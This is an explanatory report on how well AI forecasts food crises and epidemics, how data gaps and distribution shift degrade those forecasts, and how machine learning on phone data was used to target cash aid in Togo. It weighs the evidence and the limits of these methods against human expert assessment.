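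News reports may give earlier warning of food crises. *Reading between the lines*, by Balashankar, Zimmer and colleagues, describes a model that tracks mentions of nearly 170 risks, such as pests and floods, in more than 11 million articles. They report that it predicts outbreaks of food crisis up to a year ahead with 46 per cent higher accuracy than existing systems. In Yambio, South Sudan, mentions of crop pests peaked in September 2016 as the fall armyworm spread. The model predicted a crisis three months before the official food security phase changed, while satellite measures of vegetation gave one month's notice. This is a single success chosen by the developers, and it does not show how often a burst of pest stories is followed by no crisis.

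### Rare crises and rarer catastrophes

Scores vary enormously between countries. The table gives results for the decision-tree model, predicting IPC phases three months ahead.

| Country | How common crises were (no-skill score) | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Haiti | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Somalia | 0.351 | 0.682 |
| Nigeria | 0.092 | 0.429 |
| Liberia | 0.136 | 0.131 |

The model scored higher in countries where crises were more common. For IPC phases, the rank correlation between crisis frequency and score was above 0.92, where 1 would mean that the countries fell in the same order on both. A shortage of data can't explain Nigeria's low score, because the country supplied more than 11,000 test observations.

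Part of this pattern comes from how the score works. Haiti's perfect result is barely better than assuming a crisis everywhere, whereas Nigeria's 0.429 is more than four times what guessing would achieve. In Liberia the model did no better than chance. Crises can be predictable even where they are rare. In Kenya they made up only 9 per cent of cases under FEWS NET's classification, and the model still scored 0.807. But Nigeria's score of 0.429 means that, averaged across levels of recall, more than half of the alarms an agency there received would be false.

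Machefer and colleagues also tried to predict emergencies (phase 4 or worse) and sudden falls into crisis. Each made up less than 5 per cent of cases in half of the test periods. No model predicted either satisfactorily, and the researchers left both out of the rest of the analysis. Relief agencies would gain most from advance notice of these events, since they already know about districts that have been in phase 3 for years.

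A global catastrophe is far rarer than an emergency in one district, so a larger share of the alarms for it would be false, even if the model were just as good at telling crises from quiet periods. For example, a model might raise an alarm before 90 per cent of crises and also in 5 per cent of quiet periods. If crises occur in 40 per cent of periods, 92 per cent of its alarms are right. That share falls to 15 per cent if crises occur in 1 per cent of periods, and to less than 2 per cent if they occur in 0.1 per cent.

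A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. By the *C*/*L* rule, the larger the possible loss, the lower the probability at which it makes sense to act, so a 2 per cent chance of a global food collapse could justify filling grain stores. It is harder to check that the probability is 2 per cent and not 0.02 per cent. World harvests have rarely dropped by more than 5 per cent since 1961, so there are no modern examples of such a collapse with which to train a model or measure its false alarms. AI forecasts can help with the smaller crises that might combine into a catastrophe, and so reduce the chance that one becomes global, but there is no comparable evidence that they can predict the catastrophe itself.

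### Good predictors that are not causes

Machefer and colleagues also measured how much each input contributed to the forecasts, then separately estimated which inputs cause crises. For the causal estimates, they compared months when an input was unusually bad for a district with that district's other months, adjusting for factors such as weather that could affect both the input and the risk of crisis. The effects below are percentage-point changes in the chance of IPC phase 3 or worse three months later. The two conflict rows use different databases of violent events, ACLED and UCDP.

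| Input | Weight in the forecasts | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-price level | 2.71 | 0.4 | −0.5 to 1.4 |
| Rainfall deficit | 1.63 | 1.9 | 0.6 to 3.2 |
| Food-price spike | 0.59 | 1.0 | 0.1 to 1.8 |
| Conflict events (ACLED) | 0.35 | 1.7 | 0.8 to 2.6 |
| Conflict events (UCDP) | 0.16 | 4.9 | 3.1 to 6.8 |

The level of food prices is the strongest predictor of food crises, but it has no detectable effect on them. Prices stay high for years in some places, and those places also tend to be hungry, so the price level helps distinguish hungrier districts from others. It does little to explain why a particular district gets worse in a particular month. Fighting contributes little to most forecasts, but when it flares up in a district, the chance of a crisis there rises.

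High food prices may still be harmful, because the researchers lacked a good comparison month for 89 per cent of the observations on price levels and could easily have missed a real effect. The effects they found are small, and a hidden factor that raised the likelihood of both the shock and the crisis by 20 to 40 per cent could account for those in the table. The conflict result is more robust because it also holds for FEWS NET phases, where the effects of the rainfall deficit and the price spike are no longer statistically clear.

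The difference between a predictor and a cause matters most when the same software both forecasts and advises. A minister who treats the top predictors as a list of things to fix might subsidise food where prices are always high and overlook a new front line that is cutting villages off from their market. The model also does not predict wars. In the Palestinian territories, the weight of conflict in its forecasts rose by 79 per cent in October 2023, the month the war in Gaza began.

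### Can AI forecast an epidemic?

Epidemic forecasting has a better testing system than famine forecasting. Since the 2013–14 flu season, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has collected forecasts from many research teams through its FluSight challenge, and it now runs similar hubs for other diseases. Teams submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. The CDC also combines them into an ensemble, a joint forecast in which the errors of individual models partly cancel out.

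Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten seasons of forecasts in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* and found that the ensemble was among the top performers in every season. No type of model, including machine learning, was consistently best. Teams that had taken part for more years tended to forecast better.

Google researchers reported in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) that their system had beaten the CDC's COVID-19 ensemble. The system uses a language model to write forecasting programs, tests them, and keeps improving the most promising ones. On past data from the 2024–25 season, its average error was 25.9, 11 per cent below the ensemble's 29.1. Error was measured by the weighted interval score, which penalises forecasts that miss the outcome or give too wide a range.

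Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced a flaw in the comparison to late hospital reports. If a state reports 200 admissions one week and later corrects the figure to 300, a team forecasting at the time sees only the 200. Google's system ran after the season had ended and used the corrected figures. Where the latest figure had hardly changed, the system and the ensemble were equally accurate. Where it had changed by more than a quarter, the system's error was 31 per cent lower than the ensemble's. Bracher and Funk conclude that the corrections explain virtually all of the system's 11 per cent gain. Machefer and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem in their famine data, because they filled gaps in the price series using later prices, but they expect its effect to be minor.

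A revised version of Google's system then competed in real time, which rules out such a leak. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that during the 2025–26 season the system's forecasts consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common lung infection. According to Bracher and Funk, it topped the leaderboard for all three. This is the strongest evidence that AI can forecast epidemics at least as well as groups of expert teams. The system also handled RSV with little past data to learn from, which makes the result more relevant to a new disease.

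A forecasting model's performance can change a lot from one season to the next. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes a flu model that adapts a technique for filling in missing parts of images. In 2023–24 it ranked 24th of 27 models, and the ranges that should have contained the outcome 90 per cent of the time did so only 72 per cent of the time. After improvements, it ranked first of 36 in 2024–25 on absolute error but 11th on relative error. The biggest states contribute a large part of absolute error, so a model can rank first on that measure by doing well in those states.

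Human forecasts outside the hubs have been less accurate. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, examined Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Its flu forecasts in early 2026 ranked at about the 17th percentile of the models submitted to the CDC. For measles, a simple statistical model using only past case counts scored about 34 per cent better than the bettors. These markets were small, with 15,000 to 25,000 dollars traded on flu in an average week, so they are poor evidence of how accurately well-informed people could forecast.

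Public health experts had mixed success when forecasting a whole season. In August 2025 the CDC expected the combined winter peak of flu, COVID-19 and RSV admissions to be within 20 per cent of the previous year's, and it was. But CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that COVID-19 admissions peaked at 2.0 per 100,000 people, down from 4.2 a year earlier, when the agency had expected a similar or higher peak. The combined peak was still within the expected range because flu caused most of the admissions that week, and the flu season was about as severe as the agency had expected. A seasonal forecast can't be compared directly with AI forecasts made up to about three weeks ahead.

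Even the best methods are still weak at forecasting sudden changes. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) warned that ensemble forecasts may miss rapid shifts in a disease's course, and that accuracy had dropped during such shifts that season. *EpiCastBench* (2026) compared models on a range of epidemic datasets. General-purpose AI models pretrained on large collections of time-series data did best overall. Their accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead, and their advantage was less reliable on short records consisting mostly of zeros, which is usually what the early record of a new outbreak looks like.

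There is less evidence that AI can detect outbreaks than that it can forecast familiar diseases. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes a system in which a language model assesses disease reports and chooses among several forecasting models. In one case study, the system detected a rise in cyclosporiasis, a parasitic intestinal illness, before the official outbreak notice, while the comparison methods barely responded. One success does not show how often the system raises false alarms, which a health ministry would need to know before deciding how many alarms its staff could investigate.

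Three weeks' notice is enough to move nurses, open wards and cancel routine operations, but much too short to make 33 million respirators. So in an extreme pandemic, a good forecast would mainly help officials use supplies they had already stored. The real-time tests of Google's system and of the image-based flu model also took place in the United States, which has a large hospital reporting system, and covered diseases that doctors knew well.

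### Who pays for early action?

Donors set aside very little aid money for acting on warnings. Anticipatory action frameworks received 1 per cent of international humanitarian aid in 2025, according to figures from the aid-research network ALNAP that Machefer and colleagues cite. The share was below 1 per cent in 2023, according to Development Initiatives' *Falling short?*. Total international humanitarian funding fell by 20 per cent in 2025 to its lowest level in a decade, according to ALNAP's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026*.

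The number of frameworks is growing faster than the funding for them. There were 262 active frameworks in 2025, up from 154 the year before. The Climate Centre reports that agencies activated frameworks 146 times in 54 countries and released almost 120 million dollars. That is about 12.50 dollars for each of the 9.6 million people reached. Most frameworks cover floods, droughts and tropical storms. These would pay nothing when fighting breaks out, even though conflict is the cause with the strongest evidence in the famine research.

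Early cash seems to help the people who get it. Balashankar and colleagues summarise a study in Nepal that compared households given cash before severe flooding with households given aid afterwards. Those paid early ate more and were 19 per cent less likely to fall back on harmful ways of coping. In Niger, small regular payments ahead of droughts raised consumption by 10 per cent on average. The Niger payments did not depend on a forecast, so that study is better evidence for giving poor families money before a drought than for any warning system.

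Broader evaluations are also favourable, though their methods are weaker. GPPi's *Getting Ahead of Humanitarian Crises*, which the German foreign office commissioned to evaluate its own spending, found that early action reduced losses and that communities clearly preferred it. The evidence came mostly from interviews, a survey of partner organisations and visits to three countries. Savings were smaller than they could have been, partly because agencies didn't always reuse their plans. *Anticipatory Action* (2025), from the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, estimates that early action in the 2023–24 southern African drought had a net benefit 30 per cent above that of a traditional response, with help arriving six to ten months sooner. The timing advantage is more credible than the exact percentage, which depends on a guess about what would have happened without early aid.

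### Somalia in 2026

On 5 February 2026 the Somali government activated its national plan for food crises for the first time. The statistics bureau had been tracking the risks, the planning ministry ran the technical consultations, and the prime minister gave final approval, according to the World Bank's *Joint Communiqué* (2026). The activation brought 50 million dollars for early response from a World Bank emergency fund. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* adds that this was complemented by a 35-million-dollar grant and 63 million euros from the European Union. The bank says a regular monitoring report supported the decision, and does not mention an AI forecast as the trigger. The case is therefore useful for judging whether warnings lead to action, but provides little evidence of how well AI predicts food crises.

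The $50 million came before famine but after a food crisis had begun. An IPC analysis that month put 6.5 million Somalis in phase 3 (crisis) or worse, including more than 2 million in phase 4 (emergency). The money amounted to less than $8 for each of the 6.5 million. The UK government reported other aid as well, saying that more than 500,000 people affected by drought were receiving emergency cash and that a drought insurance policy had paid the Somali government $3.4 million.

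Activating a plan also did not guarantee that larger aid programmes would continue. Two weeks later, the World Food Programme warned that its food aid in Somalia could stop by April without new funding, as TRT Afrika's *UN warns millions at risk in Somalia as food aid nears end* (2026) reported. The Red Cross federation IFRC warned that famine would become an active risk if the October–December rains failed, which would be the fifth failed season in a row. It is too early to tell whether the February money kept a severe crisis from becoming a famine.

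### When a forecast famine happens anyway

Somalia also has the best-known case of a famine that experts forecast but nobody averted. In August 2010, after forecasts of poor rains, FEWS NET began warning of a food crisis in the Horn of Africa. Warnings continued through the winter and spring as the rains failed. Most of the emergency money came only after the UN declared a famine in parts of southern Somalia in July 2011. Researchers later estimated that about 258,000 people had died.

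A better model would have done little to change this. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had barred many aid agencies, and American counter-terrorism rules made donors wary of sending food there. In Tufts University's *Predicting the Conditions That Create Famine* (2026), the nutrition researcher Paul Howe calls such an obstacle a "hold". Drought, war or an economic shock puts pressure on people's food supply, but the pressure leads to famine only when a hold also stops relief from reaching them. In southern Sudan in 1998, war and drought created the pressure, and a ban on humanitarian flights was one of the holds.

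Forecasting models include plenty of data on pressures such as drought, but much less on whether relief can reach people. An official can ban relief flights overnight, for example, and rainfall records can't predict the ban. Some changes in access are visible in advance, however, and analysts could add them to a forecast by tracking which roads, ports and airstrips relief workers can use.

Political priorities, scarce resources and obstacles to delivery may also prevent action even when a forecast is accurate, according to Curtis, Swanson and Welsh in *AI and Global Food Security*. Officials may distrust a model they had no part in designing. Kenya's national drought authority worked with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a machine-learning tool that forecasts acute malnutrition, and the government runs it internally on its own data. This should make officials more likely to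 trust the forecasts, but it does not give them a budget for acting on them.

Triggers agreed in advance deal with delay more directly, because donors commit the money before the crisis and no one has to argue over each new warning. They work only while donors have money to commit, and in a global food shortage many donors would be looking for grain themselves.

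## What happens to AI forecasts when a crisis cuts off data or has no precedent?

A famine forecast needs recent figures on prices, rainfall, fighting and how much people are eating. A war or a funding cut can stop those figures from arriving. They can also keep arriving after a crisis has changed what they mean, so a model applies old patterns to a new situation. Researchers call this distribution shift. Software can partly make up for missing data, but distribution shift is harder to handle because the forecasts still look normal. A global catastrophe would probably bring both problems at once.

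### The famine network that went offline

In January 2025 the US government, which funds FEWS NET, paused foreign aid and the network went offline. *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* (Mersie, 2025) reported that the closure also crippled data gathering for the IPC, another warning system.

The network relaunched its website that summer, promised regular country reports from July, and said its teams would work to fill the gaps in their data (FEWS NET, 2025). Gaps in satellite data are easy to fill because images from February are still available in June, but nobody can reliably find out that late what a family ate in February. The World Bank says the pause disrupted two of that year's three regular assessment rounds, leaving only one to inform its preliminary hunger estimate for 2025.

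On 14 August 2026 FEWS NET published an outlook on food aid needs that left out Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen. In its *Food Assistance Outlook Brief*, FEWS NET had earlier expected Afghanistan alone to account for 5 to 10 per cent of all the needs it tracks. According to *Statement From Dr. Rajiv J. Shah, President of The Rockefeller Foundation* (Shah, 2026), 38.1 million people in the three countries face crisis-level hunger or worse this year.

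The United States had already cut aid to all three countries, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior US aid official, told NPR that the administration did not want its own system documenting the damage from those cuts. The State Department said coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost. On 31 August it told NPR that reporting on the three countries would resume in September, but it is unclear whether that happened. FEWS NET had also published nothing on Gaza since the previous autumn.

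The August gap came after FEWS NET's *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026) had warned in June that extreme flooding could bring famine to parts of southern Somalia. The country still received warnings from a second system, the IPC. In September, IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) reported a new risk of famine from El Niño flooding, and in November an IPC update found that the risk around the city of Baidoa was receding. Having two systems helped, though the events of 2025 suggest that they are less independent than they look.

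### Fewer surveys, and fewest where hunger is worst

The loss of data goes well beyond one network. The 2026 edition of the Global Report on Food Crises, an annual count by UN agencies and their partners, had its lowest country coverage in a decade. Of the 65 countries and territories it selected, 18 had no data on acute hunger or none that met its technical requirements. The World Bank estimates that in 2025 about 44 million people were living in crisis-affected areas of countries without usable data, out of 335 million across all 65. That is 13 per cent, or about one in eight. (The bank also writes of "nearly one in three", which its own totals do not support.)

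Field surveys have also shrunk. The FAO figures below come from *New Global Report on Food Crises, 2026* (2026), which summarizes the same annual count. The other two rows come from the World Bank.

| Measure | 2024 or previous report | 2025 or latest report |
|---|---|---|
| World Food Programme household interviews | 1.1 million | 800,000 |
| Interviews in the emergency surveys of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | about 170,000 | 118,000 |
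| Share of needed data available across 22 humanitarian operations | 74% | 68% |

Food security data was the weakest of the six kinds in the last row, at 46 per cent. The UN's refugee and migration agencies have each cut their data staff by around 40 per cent, and in some places aid agencies have disbanded networks of local interviewers that took years to build. When West and Central African countries carried out their joint hunger assessment in March 2026, only two of 18 could support it with newly collected field data.

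In Sudan, where a famine was under way, the 2026 analysis covered only 56 of 195 localities and displacement settlements, with about 8.3 million of the country's 47.5 million people. Earlier analyses had covered the whole country, so FSNWG (2026), a working group that tracks hunger in East and Central Africa, warned that its new regional totals were probably too low and not comparable with the old ones.

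Gaps like these make the estimate biased as well as less precise, because the places surveyors can't reach are often the hungriest. For example, a country might have ten districts of 100,000 people each, with 10 per cent of people in crisis in seven districts and 60 per cent in the three under siege. The true total is 250,000 people in crisis. If the survey misses the three besieged districts and analysts assume they resemble the rest, the estimate is 100,000. Anyone comparing that with a complete survey from the month before would wrongly conclude that hunger had fallen by more than half.

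### How a model handles a gap

Many forecasting models need a complete row of inputs for each district, so their developers either discard incomplete rows or fill the gaps with guesses. Machefer and colleagues also tested models that accept missing values. When a district has no price on record, their decision-tree software sends the district down whichever branch gave the smaller errors in training. If crises often followed missing prices in the training data, a missing price can therefore raise the estimated risk.

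Machefer and colleagues then removed one of the most useful inputs, the phases that experts had previously assigned to each district. Some models' F1 scores fell by as much as 20 percentage points, but for the models that accept missing values, no measure fell by more than 7 points. This is good evidence that a forecast can withstand the loss of some recent assessments, at least when the other inputs are still available.

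The data end in 2024, so they are weaker evidence about an event like the 2025 shutdown. Before then, a missing value might have meant fighting near a market, but in February 2025 it could simply mean that officials in Washington had frozen a contract, regardless of conditions in the district. A model that treated missing values as a sign of danger would have raised its risk estimates in many places for no good reason.

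Losing the expert phases for a long time would do more damage, because the model is also trained to predict them and its developers check its forecasts against them. A model can run for months without new phases, but during that time nobody can retrain it on recent crises or measure how often it is wrong.

### When the figures arrive but mean something else

A forecasting model estimates P(*y* | *x*), the probability of an outcome *y*, such as a crisis, given the conditions *x*. Distribution shift means that the cases the model is used on follow a different pattern from those in its training data.

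Sometimes only the conditions are unfamiliar. Suppose food prices in the training data never rose more than three standard deviations above normal. A decision tree can't learn a threshold beyond the highest price in that data, so it treats a rise of eight standard deviations the same as a rise of three. It would still predict a high risk but could not distinguish a bad year from a collapse of the world grain market.

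The relationship between conditions and outcomes can also change, and aid cuts are probably changing it now. US money used to help the World Food Programme feed about 2 million Somalis a month, according to NPR. By August 2026 the programme was feeding 350,000, on half rations. A model trained on the earlier years reflects how much hunger follows a drought when a lot of aid arrives. The same drought should now cause more hunger, and a model without good data on aid would underestimate it.

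A crisis can even reverse what a familiar measure indicates. UNICEF told NPR that a lack of money has closed 205 Somali clinics that fed malnourished children. Admissions could now fall because mothers have no clinic within reach, rather than because fewer children are malnourished. A model that uses admissions as a warning sign would then lower its risk estimate as the situation got worse.

The war in Ukraine was a much larger shift. *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026) quotes Dave English, a FEWS NET data engineer, asking how a global model could account for major producers of wheat and fertiliser suddenly stopping exports. A model trained mostly on droughts predicts a lower risk of hunger when local rain is good. But in 2022, people in a city that relied on imported wheat could have had good rain and still been unable to afford bread.

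English's question does not show how badly any particular model did in 2022. Models trained today have data from that year and may cope better with a similar shock. But data from one war are of little use for predicting the next shock, which could involve rice instead of wheat or last for years instead of months. The records also contain nothing like the loss of half the world's food imports, which Jehn and colleagues simulated for a severe global catastrophe.

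### How models coped with COVID-19

COVID-19 was the biggest recent test of forecasting in an unfamiliar crisis, and it disrupted at least one model for a different illness. Many American hospitals used software from the company Epic to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital had to turn the model off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients, a case of distribution shift, and the software was raising too many false alarms. Staff would have taken longer to notice the problem if the model had started to miss cases instead.

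Models built for COVID-19 itself did badly for other reasons. The first version of *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 models and rated all of them at high risk of bias, meaning that they would probably perform worse in practice than their developers reported. The 2022 update covered 606 models, or new tests of existing models, that predicted how patients would fare. It rated 545 at high risk of bias and 29 at low risk. The most common fault was too few patients.

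In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed models that read chest scans. They found 2,212 studies from 2020, examined the 62 that passed their quality checks, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some developers had used scans of adults with COVID-19 and, for comparison, scans of young children with ordinary pneumonia. A model could score well on that test by telling adults from children, which would be useless on an adult ward.

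Most of the faults the two reviews found came from haste, small samples and poor data, although the reviews are often cited as proof that AI fails when the world changes. The reviews are still relevant to a new global crisis, because developers would again be rushed and have very little data at the start.

Epidemic forecasting had a fairer test, because teams had to submit their forecasts before the outcome was known. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases that 24 teams sent to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Most models beat a naive forecast overall. But as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, the ranges that should have contained the true figure 95 per cent of the time did so less than half the time. The teams used conventional epidemic models and statistics as well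 as machine learning, so this weakness was not specific to AI.

Deaths were easier to forecast than turning points in cases, because deaths follow reported cases by several weeks, while a turning point comes with much less warning. If a new variant has only just begun to spread, last month's case counts contain almost no trace of it, so a model that extends the recent trend will produce a wrong forecast with high confidence.

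Methods have improved since then. Wynants and colleagues found some promising models, including the 4C Mortality Score, a simple points system that British researchers built from the records of more than 35,000 hospital patients. Google's forecasting system did well in real time in 2025–26, but only on familiar diseases. Nobody has yet tested the newer systems in the first months of a new pandemic.

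### Should models replace the analysts?

As aid budgets fall, some people see AI as a way to keep famine warnings going with fewer staff. In the University of Maryland's *AI Can Help Predict Food Crises, but Experts Advise Caution*, Weston Anderson, a geographer at the university, says repeated cuts have put "tremendous pressure" on warning systems to save money with AI. He is the lead author of *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security* (Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues, 2026), a commentary that argues for using AI selectively and under expert oversight.

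The commentary's main objection to full automation is that models perform poorly where data are scarce, miss new threats and fail to detect false information. Armed groups sometimes alter data on purpose, according to *Experts call for “human-in-the-loop” AI to safeguard global food security*, a summary from WorldPop, the population-mapping institute that one of the co-authors directs. An analyst who knows the district might see that a reported price is impossible because the road to that market has been closed for weeks, but a model could detect the error only if it had data on the road.

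Anderson and his co-authors want analysts to use AI. Language models have already saved hours of manual work by digitising agricultural reports. The group recommends that independent auditors accredit forecasting models, that developers track each version, and that people review every forecast before it is released.

Two of the co-authors, English and Tim Hoffine, work for FEWS NET, which has an interest in the outcome. But Mélissande Machefer and Michele Meroni, who build the forecasting models, are also co-authors, so the argument doesn't come only from analysts with jobs to protect. The piece is an expert commentary that didn't test analysts against software, so it can't show how many errors human review would catch.

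There is a good case for relying more on models. Some tolerate missing inputs, and satellites can photograph fields that are too dangerous for surveyors to visit. News reports can provide monthly information at the district level, and PreventionWeb says the pilot of the news-based model covered 37 countries. Other models estimate how many people are short of food in places with no current survey, and can explain up to 81 per cent of the variation in insufficient food consumption. Shah wants warning systems to make more use of AI, satellites and mobile phones, and to give local people those tools. In the same statement, he protests against the loss of FEWS NET's data.

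Satellite images can mislead people who don't know the area. FEWS NET tried using them to track herds in East Africa, where many families depend on livestock for food and income. The satellites took their pictures at noon, when cattle shelter from the sun under trees, so analysts found no cattle. More images taken at the same hour would have repeated the error. Correcting it required someone who knew how cattle behave, but the fix could be as simple as taking the pictures at another time of day.

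Human assessments are also wrong quite often. In *Official estimates of global food insecurity undercount acute hunger*, Lentz, Baylis and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 10,000 IPC assessments with the survey measures available to the committees that made them. They estimated that the assessments missed about one in five people who were in crisis or worse, though no one has a perfect count of the hungry to check this figure against. An area enters phase 3 when at least 20 per cent of its people are in that condition, and the number of assessments that fell just below that line is hard to explain as chance. When the measures disagreed, the committees seem to have leaned towards the more optimistic ones.

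Some of the pressure on human assessors comes from governments, which often resist the word "famine" because it can scare off investors. Michelle Jurkovich, who studies food aid policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, told NPR that a warning system loses its credibility if governments can influence it, including by deciding where it may collect data. Automating the forecast would remove the debate among assessors, but a government could still keep surveyors out of a province.

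Most existing models learn to predict the phases that the committees assign, so the undercount also weakens the case for replacing the committees with these models. A model that reproduced the IPC's judgements perfectly would miss the same one in five people. Developers could avoid this error by training on household surveys instead, but agencies are now collecting less of that data.

### Could cheap forecasts speed up the loss of surveys?

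Surveys are expensive, and a model can keep producing hunger maps for some time after the surveys stop, so a donor may decide that they are not worth funding. Ending them would save money at once, and the maps would look the same as before. The forecasts would get worse as conditions moved away from those in the training data, but without surveys nobody could measure by how much.

As surveys are lost, a model's errors quickly become hard to measure. Suppose surveyors check 100 districts in crisis and find that the model missed 20. They can be fairly confident that its true miss rate is between 13 and 29 per cent. If they check only 10 districts and find 2 misses, the plausible range is 3 to 56 per cent, so a donor could not tell whether the model misses almost no crises or more than half of them.

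Surveys are declining, and Anderson describes pressure to cut costs with AI. It is reasonable to fear that cheap forecasts are speeding up the decline, but this has not yet been observed. There is no documented case of a donor cancelling a hunger survey because a model could take its place, and the Global Report on Food Crises attributes data gaps to limited funding, restrictions on collecting or sharing data, and the low priority given to data.

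The World Bank's analysis points out that food security data cost millions, while the decisions that depend on them involve billions. If donors won't pay for full coverage, they could pay for surveys in a random sample of districts each season, which would be enough to check a model's error rate and give it some new cases to learn from. The sample would have to include dangerous districts, because a model checked only in safe places would remain untested where famine is most likely.

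## Can AI help distribute scarce aid and get governments to cooperate?

Even with a good forecast and money to act on it, officials have to decide who gets help first. When a shortage crosses borders, governments also have to keep selling food to one another. AI's record in choosing who gets aid has been measured, but only in crises much smaller than a global catastrophe, and it has almost no record in getting governments to cooperate.

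### Finding poor people by phone in Togo

When COVID-19 reached Togo in March 2020, lockdowns stopped many people from working, and the government had no list of who was poor. In April it launched Novissi, a cash programme that people joined by mobile phone. The first phase paid about 510,000 people in and around the capital, chosen because the voter register listed them as informal workers. That rule was quick to apply but did not pick out the poorest people, most of whom live in the countryside.

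For the rural phase, the government worked with GiveDirectly and a team of researchers to choose recipients in two steps, described in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022). First, they identified the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas, using wealth estimates that software had made from satellite images. Then they surveyed thousands of phone subscribers about their living conditions and matched the answers to each person's phone records. A machine-learning model learned which patterns of phone use went with poverty and gave other subscribers a score. The scores were a rough guide, with a correlation of between 0.41 and 0.46 with the survey measures, where 1 would be perfect.

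The programme could afford to pay 29 per cent of people in those cantons, so the researchers asked how many of the poorest 29 per cent each method would miss. They also simulated a national programme using an earlier household survey, which let them include a means test. This test estimates a household's income from facts such as its possessions and the education of its members. To use it, a government needs a recent social registry that lists those facts for every household, and Togo had none.

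| How the programme picks recipients | Poorest people missed, rural Novissi | Poorest people missed, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 70% | 71% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Perfectly calibrated means test | no data | 37% |

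In the rural programme, the phone method reached 47% of the poorest people, compared with 39% for targeting by prefecture and 30% for a lottery, but it still missed more than half. Nationally, it did slightly worse than giving the money to farm workers, which needs no machine learning, and much worse than the means test. The means test had a slight advantage in this comparison because its data were fully up to date, whereas real means tests lose accuracy as their data age.

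The rural comparison may instead favour the model, because the researchers trained it to predict the same estimate they used to define the poorest. They relied on this estimate because the phone survey could not measure what people consumed, and it captured about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption.

The model also needed recent data. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the right people dropped by 10 to 14 per cent, nearly as much as the method had gained over targeting by area. A government that built such a system in calm years and left it unused until a crisis could lose most of the benefit.

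### Who was invisible to it

The 53 per cent figure covers only people with phones. About 15 per cent of Togolese households had no phone, and in rural areas 33 per cent of women owned one, compared with 71 per cent of men. Several people could share a handset to register if each had their own SIM card and voter ID. But a new SIM card had no calling history to score, and 27 per cent of registrations came from numbers that the researchers could not match to past records.

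Many eligible people never registered, so the model's accuracy made no difference to them. Roughly 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 per cent of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. Multiplying these figures by the model's 47 per cent suggests that the programme reached about 14 per cent of the poorest people who could have joined. This estimate is rough because the stages overlap, but it shows that radio advertising and a simpler menu could have mattered as much as a better algorithm.

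Among the people it scored, the model did not systematically rank women or any ethnic group as richer than they were. The bias against rural women came from unequal phone ownership.

Novissi's main advantage was speed. It registered and paid people without face-to-face contact when surveyors could not safely go out to build a registry. But it depended on phone networks and mobile money, which could fail in a pandemic severe enough to keep power workers at home.

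### What later studies found

A means test costs money that could otherwise go to poor families. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) puts the median cost of surveying a household in Ethiopia at 13 dollars, for a programme that pays each recipient 100 dollars. Suppose a programme covers 100,000 households and has 2.9 million dollars, enough to pay 29 per cent of them. Surveying everyone would cost 1.3 million dollars and leave enough for 16,000 payments. If the means test were as accurate as the one in Togo, about 10,000 of those would go to the right households. If phone screening cost nothing, the programme could make all 29,000 payments, and about 14,500 would go to the right households. With payments of 500 dollars and a budget five times as large, the survey would be worth its cost, because about 16,600 payments would reach the right households, more than with phone screening.

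*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from data on Bangladesh and Togo. Means tests were the most accurate method, but phone-based targeting was more cost-effective when the budget was small relative to the number of households screened. The paper estimates that phone-based targeting would be the best choice for up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes. Better algorithms may not raise that share much. According to *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025), the gains from more flexible machine learning are often modest and vary from place to place.

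A randomised trial of Novissi itself produced a more worrying result for crisis use. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, found from surveys that the cash improved food security and mental health. They did not get similar results from phone records, even with methods that had predicted wealth well in Togo. They think phone data are bad at detecting short-term changes among rural people who started out about equally poor. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, describes a four-country study in which phone records were also better at estimating lasting wealth than food security.

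The 2022 paper suggested that a future model might find the people whose consumption had fallen most since a disaster began, but the trial makes that look much harder. In a sudden food shortage, the people in most danger may include shopkeepers and drivers who were managing well a month earlier, and their phone records could still resemble those of people with enough to eat.

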